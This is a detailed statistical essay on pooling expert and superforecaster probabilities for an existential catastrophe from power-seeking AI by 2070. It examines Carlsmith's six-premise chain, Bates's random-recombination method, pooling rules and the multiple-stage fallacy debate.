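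| Premise | Plain average | Weighted average | Product of plain averages so far | Product of weighted averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 67.2% | 64.1% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 52.2% | 61.6% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| High-impact failures | 57.6% | 66.1% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| Disempowerment | 53.3% | 73.7% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Catastrophe | 83.8% | 94.0% | 5.6% | 11.2% |

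Pessimists get more weight because of what a conditional probability means, not because of favouritism. The reviewers' probabilities for the Disempowerment premise assume that APS systems exist, alignment has turned out to be hard and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. In that world, Kokotajlo would have predicted events much better than Thorstad, so a group that started out trusting them equally would have good reason to give Kokotajlo more weight.

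### Medians and odds

The median and geometric-odds pools are lower when each reviewer's answers are multiplied before pooling, whereas the arithmetic pool is higher. The median pool is lower because a single low answer can greatly reduce a reviewer's product, but counts as only one answer below the median when each premise is pooled separately. Anonymous 1, for example, was above the median on Timelines, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, but gave 10% for High-impact failures, and their product was 2.3%. No reviewer gave all six median answers (65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%), and the product of those answers, 9.6%, is higher than six of the nine reviewers' own products.

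With the geometric-odds pool, the difference comes from scaling up the geometric means for yes and no so that they add to 100%. For Alignment difficulty, the nine answers have a geometric mean of 26.4% for yes and 41.1% for no. These add to only 67.5%, so the pooled answer is 26.4/67.5 = 39.1%. Pooling each premise before multiplying applies this rescaling at all six steps, which raises the result by a factor of 3.9 in total. Pooling the products instead applies it once, at the end, which raises the result by 13%.

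Without rescaling, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities is 1.2% whether the pooling comes before or after the multiplying, because both methods take the ninth root of the product of the same 54 numbers. But the same rule gives 87.4% for no catastrophe, so the two results don't add up to 100%, as was also the case with the twelve final probabilities.

The geometric-odds pool also depends on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. The 1.35% figure is based on two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain has seven, because it can stop at any of the six steps or run to the end. Taking the geometric mean of the reviewers' probabilities for each of the seven and rescaling the results to add to 100% gives a 1.75% probability of catastrophe. The arithmetic pool gives 11.2% with either two outcomes or seven.

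### When mixing reviewers makes sense

Pooling each step first would be reasonable if different people knew about different steps. Hardware forecasters might estimate only the Timelines step, and historians of industrial accidents only the step on how society responds to damage. Nobody would then have estimated every step, so there would be no individual products to pool.

Equal weights at every step also prevent a reviewer's earlier answers from affecting how much their later ones count, as they do under the weighted rule. Wallace gave 10% on Timelines, and his answers to the first four premises multiply to 2.3%. If he had answered the last premise and joined the other nine, the weighted rule would have counted Kokotajlo's view on Disempowerment about twenty times as much as his, largely because they disagree about when APS systems will arrive. Someone may find that unreasonable if they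 doubt that good judgement about dates is much evidence of good judgement about whether humans could regain control.

The reviewers' reasons favour keeping each person's answers together, though. Aschenbrenner and Soares, for example, both tied their views on the later steps to when they expected APS systems to arrive. Each reviewer's answers depend on a single view of how AI will develop, and averaging each premise separately loses the connection between them. Some of the correlation could instead come from general optimism or pessimism. If that were the whole explanation, averaging each premise separately might remove a bias, but nobody has shown that it is.

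### Bates's random recombinations

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, took the mixing much further in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay he posted to the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow. He built thousands of artificial chains by randomly combining different people's answers, and concluded that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

He borrowed the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that humans see no sign of other civilisations, although rough estimates of how many should exist are often large. Those estimates come from multiplying several very uncertain quantities, such as how often life begins on suitable planets. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that properly accounting for the uncertainty makes it not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the observable universe.

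Bates explained the idea with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average number is five billion, but finding none wouldn't be surprising.

To apply this to AI, Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's chain to a contest question set by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. The question was conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work), so Bates dropped the Timelines premise. He also set no 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give the AGI a catastrophic task.

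| Step, given all earlier steps | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
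| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

For each of the six steps, Bates's program then picked one respondent's answer at random. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds over the 5,000 results was 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean was about 9.7%. About half of the results were below 3%, which the Future Fund had given as an example of a major change from its own estimate of 15%. About one in 20 was 50% or higher.

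In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates attributed the low results to an asymmetry in multiplication. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% can't raise the product. He concluded that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether this is so. He did not think the risk was negligible, and compared 1.6% to the chance of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, saying he would have to think very hard before accepting that risk.

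### Where the 1.6% comes from

Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changes in the kind of average, rather than from taking uncertainty into account. One commenter asked why the 18.7% was so much higher than the simulation results. Bates confirmed that each line of his survey table was a geometric mean of odds and that he had then multiplied the lines, which he called "a tiny bit naughty". He said he did it because people working with such chains were implicitly doing the same.

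The geometric mean of odds gives a higher probability than the arithmetic mean when the average is well above 50%. For answers of 50% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 90.9%. Most of the survey averages are above 50%, so the effect builds up over six steps. When another commenter asked Bates to multiply the arithmetic means instead, he got 9.74%.

That is almost exactly the arithmetic mean of his 5,000 chains, as it should be. When a program draws the six answers independently, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values:

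E[X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₆]

The expected value of a random draw from the answers to a step is their average. The arithmetic mean of the recombined chains therefore equals the product of the step averages, apart from random variation and small differences due to missing answers, and can be calculated without a simulation.

The next table compares Bates's survey with the nine reviewers. The reviewer figures are calculated from the spreadsheet, and the figures for recombined chains cover every possible combination of answers.

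| Calculation | Bates's respondents | Nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% | 4.6% |
| Pool each step by arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Recombined chains, arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Recombined chains, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 1.25% |
| Each person's own chain, arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Each person's own chain, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.35% |

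In both groups, recombining the answers roughly halves the arithmetic mean, because it removes the tendency for the same people to be worried at several steps. It changes the geometric mean of odds much less. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the average logarithm of the chains' products stays the same however the answers are combined. Bates could have reported about 2% without the random draws.

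### Probabilities of probabilities

If God flips a coin to create either ten billion civilisations or none, the average number of civilisations can mislead. An average probability doesn't mislead in that way. As one commenter pointed out, if the coin had instead set the risk from AI at 3% or 33%, somebody who hadn't seen how it landed should put the risk at 18%.

The same commenter found an inconsistency in Bates's results. His simulation gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%.

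Another commenter gave an example like Ord's bet, but with known chances. You win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with both possibilities equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and 25% overall. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives only a 9% chance of winning, so anyone relying on it would turn the bet down.

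Bates answered that he wasn't especially attached to either average and wanted people to look at the whole distribution. He imagined a homeowner who believes their house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and all others 1%. The homeowner should now find out who did the wiring, and sell or rewire the house if it was Smith.

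That is a good reason to look for the information, but not to use a lower figure in the meantime. An overall 10% chance of fire implies about an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring. Taking the geometric mean of the odds with those weights gives 2.3%. An insurer that priced policies on many such houses at 2.3% would soon go bankrupt.

A further objection concerns the distribution itself. One respondent might think a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. Another might think alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both would answer 50% on the survey, but only the second thinks we could be in either a low-risk world or a high-risk one. The spread of the answers shows how much respondents disagree, not how much the risk varies between the worlds that any one of them considers possible, so Bates's claim that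 the actual world is probably a low-risk one goes beyond his data.

Even if such worlds exist, what funders should do depends on why they differ. Suppose a quarter of respondents say that alignment will almost certainly be easy and the rest say that it will almost certainly be hard. Their answers would look the same whether the difficulty is a fixed fact about the technology or depends on whether careless developers have access to AGI. If it is fixed, safety work may achieve little whether alignment is easy or hard, but if it depends on access, people may be able to change it.

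### The independence of the draws

Bates said the biggest limitation of his essay was its assumption that the answers are independent. A commenter had illustrated the problem with two people, Aida and Bjorn, who deserve equal trust. Aida gives 10% at each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn, which average 47%. Drawing each answer at random from either of them would give products that average only 2.6%, because 62 of the 64 possible combinations mix their answers.

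Bates defended the method by checking the correlations between his respondents' answers. He found more correlations than chance would produce, but thought they mostly involved the alignment step. He also compared the recombined chains with the respondents' own chains, and estimated from the difference that correlation might be lowering his result by about half. He didn't consider this fatal when the uncertainty covered an order of magnitude or more.

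Some of his other figures suggest that the low answers were quite concentrated. Five respondents gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, for a total of 19 low answers from ten people. If those 19 had been scattered at random over all respondents and steps, we would expect fewer than one person to have three or more, but three people did. Recombination spreads their low answers across many artificial chains, most of which otherwise contain answers from people who were more worried.

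At a commenter's suggestion, Bates then removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step and ran the simulation again. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He said he had completely overlooked this limitation. The trimming was the same at both ends, so such a large increase means the original 1.6% mostly reflected a handful of very low answers.

Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its 2023 contest for challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The award restarted the dispute in the announcement's comments. Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant and said the headline figure should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders objected to splitting a probability into probabilities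 of probabilities and averaging those. After rereading the essay, he accepted that Bates was combining different people's forecasts and agreed with Jaime Sevilla that independence was the greater problem.

Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds in the discussion under Schukraft's announcement, but he would have applied it to the forecasters' total probabilities. With Bates's figures, that gives about 2.3% if each total is the product of a respondent's step probabilities. Stein-Perlman's 9.7% doesn't use the geometric mean but still depends on the random recombination, since the arithmetic mean of the respondents' own products is 17.3%.

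### Recombining Carlsmith's reviewers

Bates also ran the method on the answers of Carlsmith and ten of his reviewers, to check that the survey wasn't causing the pattern. Low-risk chains again greatly outnumbered high-risk ones. In another version, he multiplied the odds of their answers by 1.5 and assumed that AGI would certainly be invented, to bring the overall risk into line with the Future Fund's. Between 35% and 40% of those chains gave a risk below 3%, about the same share as for the self-described experts in his survey. He admitted that the factor of 1.5 had no theoretical basis.

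As a further check, he took Carlsmith's figures and randomly varied each one by no more than 1%. The resulting chains stayed close to Carlsmith's total, so the method doesn't produce low numbers when the answers barely differ. Merging the six steps into four removed the most extreme low results but hardly changed the geometric mean of odds.

None of these checks tests the assumption of independence, which is a serious problem for the reviewers' answers. Thorstad gave two of the lowest answers in the spreadsheet, 0.1% on Alignment difficulty and 0.5% on Disempowerment. He is only one of the nine reviewers who answered every premise, but if a program draws each premise's answer independently from those nine, 17 of every 81 chains, or 21%, contain at least one of his two answers and therefore come out below 0.5%.

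High totals become much rarer because they require high answers at every step. Two of the nine reviewers have chain products of 30% or more, but fewer than 6% of the recombined chains reach that level. The standard deviation falls from 14.5 percentage points for the reviewers' own products to 7.0 for the recombined ones. The method is meant to show the full range of opinion, but it leaves out much of the high end. Lifland and Kokotajlo are at that end, and the views that led them to give high answers at one step also led them to give high answers at the others.

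## Whether the chain lowers every reviewer's number

The previous sections pooled the reviewers' answers without correcting them for bias. If splitting a claim into six steps makes people answer too low, most of those answers are too low, and averaging them differently won't fix that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, called this alleged error the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) recounts his example, which was election forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and given him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination.

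Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people dispute the numbers that go into the chain and whether the product covers the whole risk.

### Three ways to get too low a product

People may fail to condition fully on the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is far stronger than he looks and wins each of six stages with probability 95%, and a 90% chance that he is ordinary and wins each with probability 45%. His chance of winning any one stage, considered alone, is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a candidate who has won five stages is probably the strong kind, so his chance of winning the sixth is 86%. His chance of winning all six is 8.1%, about five times the naive figure. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know to condition on the earlier steps update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing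 one.

People may also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who ought to give each of six steps 99% should get a final probability of 94%. If 99% feels immodest and they write 90% for each step instead, they get 53%, and if they write 80%, they get 26%. A sceptic who wants a low final probability can exploit this by listing more steps.

The last complaint is that a chain can leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's figures imply a 13% chance (65% × 20%) that APS systems become feasible without strong incentives to build them, and his product includes no risk from that case. If the chance of catastrophe in that case were 10%, counting it would add 1.3 percentage points to his total.

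In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith listed all three problems before giving his own numbers. He accepted that the third applies to his argument and thought the other two might too.

### Soares on the number of steps

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that when people want to seem reasonably uncertain, their probabilities for each step drift towards 50%. The total for an argument with n steps then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two numbers, 4.4%, and Soares worried that the 5% mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided up the argument.

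Carlsmith's answers don't fit that explanation very well. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is 61%, and three answers at that level would multiply to 23%. In the three-premise version, his answers were lower on average, and the total stayed at about 5%. Any catastrophe that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three broader ones, so the shorter version should give a total at least as high. His total for the shorter version is slightly lower, but the difference is small enough to be rounding, and he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent.

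Soares ran the same test on himself. He predicted that six premises would give him a lower total than three, and they gave 69% rather than 77%. About half of the drop came from answering 90% on Alignment difficulty instead of 95%. The rest came from replacing a single 95% for the end of the argument with two answers of 95% and one of 100%. To match the single 95%, he would have had to answer about 97.5% twice, but he was rounding to the nearest 5%. So coarse rounding can lower the total even for someone who is watching for the effect.

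The appendix also reverses the argument and gives the probability that each premise is false if the earlier ones are true: 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Carlsmith worried that people think it virtuous to be sceptical of whatever claim they are shown, and wanted a version in which scepticism would count against a safe outcome. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one premise is false, and the overall probability of avoiding it is about 95%.

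Soares said this didn't answer his complaint. If someone gives 50% to each of six ways of being safe, the chance that at least one works is 63 in 64, so adding steps still makes the world look safer. He thought Carlsmith should instead write out what survival requires, and gave an example with three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). Multiplying these probabilities, which he said were not his own, gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

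Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. If people had even a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. Soares's chain can leave out routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's can leave out routes to catastrophe, so comparing the two gives a range of answers but doesn't correct either one.

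Carlsmith also argued that some claims really do require many things to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill is to divide an argument at its real uncertainties. If one hidden factor links several steps, it should become a premise of its own, as "Trump is a really effective campaigner" could have been in Silver's forecast. For AI, he suggested that such a factor could be very fast progress, an incompetent civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives. He thought any version of the argument needs about three separate claims: AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail to cope.

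Soares agreed that some arguments need many things to go wrong and others only one. He still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low, and that avoiding the error takes more skill at giving extreme conditional probabilities than he saw in the report. Their dispute is therefore about how large those probabilities should be. The number of steps can't explain why the reviewers disagree, since they answered the same six questions and reached very different products.

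### Routes outside the premises

Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't satisfy all the premises. He saw few ways for these to arise, since nearly any catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 would involve APS systems, enormous damage and human disempowerment. The premises most likely to be false in such a catastrophe are Incentives and Alignment difficulty. He doubted that cases where either is false account for more than half of the risk.

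Carlsmith's figures give a 13% chance that Incentives is the first premise to fail and a 31% chance that Alignment difficulty is, or 44% together. Adding one or two points to his total for these cases implies that catastrophe has a 2% to 5% chance in them. A 12% chance would double his total. In the larger case, where Alignment difficulty fails, safe systems are not much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, but somebody may still carelessly release a dangerous one. A reader who takes that possibility seriously could reasonably add more than Carlsmith did.

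Lifland objects that the chain leads readers to picture one system taking over instead of asking how the world could become safe. This objection matters most if there are many developers. If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of deploying a system that does enormous damage, the chance that at least one of them does is 89%. The wording of High-impact failures allows for this, because it refers to "some" deployed systems, but a reader who pictures one developer may answer 20%.

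Lifland accepted that the framing should make no difference in principle, but he thought people find it hard to keep the number of developers in mind. He wanted forecasters to also estimate the chance of reaching a safe state, and then reconcile the two estimates. His final probability of 30% is exactly the product of his six answers, so any adjustment he made for this difficulty must already be in those answers.

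### Hidden steps and inflated alternatives

Giving one overall probability avoids these problems but makes it easy to overlook how many things must go wrong. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance all happen only 35% of the time, which can surprise people who have thought only about the story as a whole. Van Gelder connected Yudkowsky's analysis with the alleged opposite error of failing to multiply the probabilities along a chain of independent events. Psychologists have also described the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts.

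Carlsmith raised this concern too. He noted that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and said it might be valuable to expand his argument into many more premises to expose requirements hidden in the existing ones. He also suspected that visions of the future this specific usually turn out to be wrong. One reader of the draft objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith took the objection seriously but didn't find it forceful on its own, because the same could be said about any proposed way for humanity to lose everything.

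Listing alternatives can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse fallacy, in which someone makes an event look likely by naming many ways it could happen. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. Someone who gives each route 10%, because they are reluctant to go lower, gets 65%. Following Soares's advice to think more about alternative routes therefore requires the same care with small probabilities that he asks for with large ones.

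In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) defended multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the total had passed a threshold he set in advance. But he agreed that it is very hard to imagine several earlier steps coming true and react as if one had seen them happen. He also admitted that an earlier version of his model had so many "other" failure categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failing for some unlisted reason.

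He thought the method generally worked well, and cited how businesses estimate what share of potential customers will complete every stage of a process. He said these estimates are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall rate. However, businesses can usually measure the stages and check the result, and Carlsmith's reviewers could do neither. A forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's draft said that good forecasters of world events often break questions down too, and that this usually lowers their estimates because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The longest chain he could remember using had four steps.

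### Direct answers and multiplied answers

Some people have answered the AI question twice, once as a whole or in a few steps, and once through a longer chain. The last column of the next table divides the odds from the first method by the odds from the second, so a ratio above 1 means the longer chain gave a lower answer. The ratios are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who answered | Direct answer or shorter chain | Longer chain | Ratio of odds |
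|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% (direct) | 43.5% | 2.4 |
| Soares | 77% (three premises) | 69% | 1.5 |
| Carlsmith | 4.6% (three premises) | 5.1% | 0.9 |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 23.2% (direct) | 18.7% | 1.3 |
| The 14 self-described experts among them | 39.1% (direct) | 29.6% | 1.5 |

All the longer chains except Carlsmith's gave lower answers. The superforecasters recruited later differed in the same direction, with 0.2% from the longer chain against 1%. But Kokotajlo and Soares already believed in the fallacy, so they expected the chain to give too low a number. In a comment under the reviews Carlsmith published, Kokotajlo cited the fallacy as a reason for the gap between his numbers. His gap therefore shows how large a correction he thought was right, and is not independent evidence that one is needed.

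Eight other reviewers gave final probabilities close to the product of their step probabilities, but this is no evidence against the fallacy, since several of them probably got the final number by multiplying.

Bates's survey is more useful because he asked the same people both questions. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* he took the similar results, 23.2% from the direct question and 18.7% from the chain, as a sign that their answers were consistent. But the 18.7% comes from pooling each step before multiplying, so this comparison understates how much the chain lowered the respondents' answers. If he also pooled the direct answers by the geometric mean of odds, 23.2% should be compared with the 2.3% that results from multiplying each respondent's own steps and then pooling the products the same way, which is a tenfold gap. If 23.2% is a plain average, it should be compared with 17.3%.

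The survey can't show why this gap exists. The direct question covered any catastrophe from out-of-control AI, including routes that the six steps leave out, so some of the gap may be legitimate. Bates also found that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and that some allowed for other disasters happening first while others assumed there would be none.

A gap between the two answers also doesn't show which is closer to the truth. A direct answer of 23% may be too high because the respondent overlooked several requirements, or a multiplied answer may be too low because they were too timid to give each one a high enough probability. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to give either a single probability or a chain, on questions whose answers later become known. Kaufman thought Yudkowsky's two examples of failure were too few to show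 whether multiplying usually helps or hurts.

### The effect on the pools

If every reviewer's odds are too low by the same factor, the geometric-odds pool's odds are too low by that factor, and the median is also too low. The arithmetic pool is affected less, because its largest contributions come from probabilities that have little room to rise. Two of the twelve final probabilities probably need no correction, since Kokotajlo and Soares had the fallacy in mind when they gave them. The next table shows the pools after doubling the odds for the other ten, or for all twelve. The factor of two is arbitrary but within the range of the ratios above.

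| Change to the final probabilities | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Double the odds of all but Kokotajlo and Soares | 20.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Double everyone's odds | 22.2% | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The pooled figures still differ by a factor of about nine after either correction. Someone who thinks the chain lowers everyone's answers has reason to raise all three figures, but not to prefer one pooling rule over another.

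But a habit that reviewers share doesn't always move their totals in the same direction. Leaving out routes can only lower a total, and failing to condition on earlier steps usually lowers it too, because the steps tend to come true together. Avoiding extreme answers lowers the totals of people who think the steps are likely and raises those of people who think they are unlikely. Someone who believes that two steps each have a 5% chance but writes 20% for both gets 4% instead of 0.25%.

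One way to undo this habit is to multiply the log-odds of each reviewer's answer to each premise by 1.5, which moves the answer away from 50%, and then multiply the six adjusted probabilities. The factor is again arbitrary, and the results are calculated from the spreadsheet. Kokotajlo's product rises from 43.5% to 66%, close to his stated 65%, and Lifland's rises from 30% to 49%. Carlsmith's barely changes, from 5.1% to 5.6%. Garfinkel's falls from 0.4% to 0.12%, and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 0.2%.

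For the nine reviewers who answered every premise, this adjustment raises the arithmetic pool of the products from 11.2% to 17% and the median from 3.5% to 4%, but lowers the geometric-odds pool from 1.35% to 0.64%. Reluctance to give extreme answers is therefore a reason to raise only the worried reviewers' numbers. The reasons for raising everyone's would have to be the omitted routes and how poorly people imagine the earlier steps coming true.

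## The superforecasters' answers to the same questions

Open Philanthropy also paid for a panel of 21 superforecasters, people picked for their accurate forecasts on other subjects. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited them to review Carlsmith's report and answer the same questions as the twelve reviewers. The panel's final median probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%.

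The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report two years later, writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) that most of the tournament's questions were about events between a month and a year away. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so luck can't explain most of their success. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says Good Judgment has since added top performers from its public forecasting site to the group, and cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

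The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. The contract was worth $231,000. The 21 reviewers first answered the questions separately in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and others joined the original 21. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

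Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes superforecasting as a team process whose useful signal comes from aggregating forecasts. By that standard, the May 2023 medians are the better guide to what the method produces. But the public spreadsheet gives individual answers only for September 2022, so nobody outside the project can pool the final-round answers by another rule.

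### Higher on three premises, lower on three

The next table compares Carlsmith's figures with the panel's medians in both rounds. The products are calculated from the columns.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Panel, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
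| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The panel was more worried than Carlsmith that people will build APS systems and that aligning them will be hard. Its final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Its medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The largest part of that difference is a factor of eight on the disempowerment premise.

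Using the panel's medians for only some premises can therefore raise the total. Combining its medians for the first three premises with Carlsmith's figures for the last three gives 10.3%.

The 0.2% and the 1% can both be correct medians, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the medians gives too low a figure here because two of the three forecasters doubt each step, but only one doubts both.

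The panel may have been like that by May 2023, or some forecasters may have answered the overall question directly without multiplying. We can't tell which from the published medians. In September 2022, by contrast, the product was higher than the stated median, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. Between the rounds, the product fell by about three quarters and the stated median roughly tripled. These changes could be partly due to people changing their minds and partly due to new people joining.

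### The first answers one by one

These are the 21 sets of first answers, sorted by final probability, with the three that aren't single numbers at the end. The spreadsheet identifies the forecasters only by number and by whether they count as AI experts. The chain products are calculated from the rows.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Final probability | Chain product |
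|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 60% | 1% | 0.0% | 5% | 0.0% | about 0% |
| Expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.000002% | 0.000002% |
| Expert 1 | 80% | 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.000009% | 0.00001% |
| Expert 6 | 9% | 95% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 95% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Expert 10 | 91.5% | 89% | 49% | 0.054% | 29% | 78% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
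| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 50% | 15% | 1% | 75% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expert 5 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 12% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 11 | 35% | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 90% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expert 7 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
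| Expert 4 | 67.5% | 72% | 70% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 0.007% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 98% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 98% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 12% | 16.0% |
| Expert 9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 95% | less than 1% | 0.01% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | none | 5% | less than 0.5% | less than 0.5%, or 5% | well below 0.5% | none |
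| Non-expert 10 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% | 20% or around 0% | 0.0002% |

Carlsmith changed two rows after talking to Good Judgment, as he explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Expert 10 had answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. This was distorting the median, so Carlsmith averaged the two sets. The averaging may be why this forecaster's final probability is 20 times the chain product, since the product of the averages can differ greatly from the average of the two products. In the original data, Non-expert 8 also answered 0.01% to several questions. Carlsmith thought the written review didn't support that number and replaced it with the looser answers in the table. This replacement has little effect on the September median, which is 0.25% (rounded to 0.3% in the spreadsheet)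 and would be 0.2% with 0.01% as Non-expert 8's final probability.

Experts 4 and 9 gave final probabilities far above their chain products. Their answers to the last few premises are close to their final probabilities, so they may have given overall probabilities for those premises instead of conditional ones. If so, their final probabilities are more trustworthy than their products. The two answers matter because together they make up 42% of the sum used to calculate the arithmetic pool.

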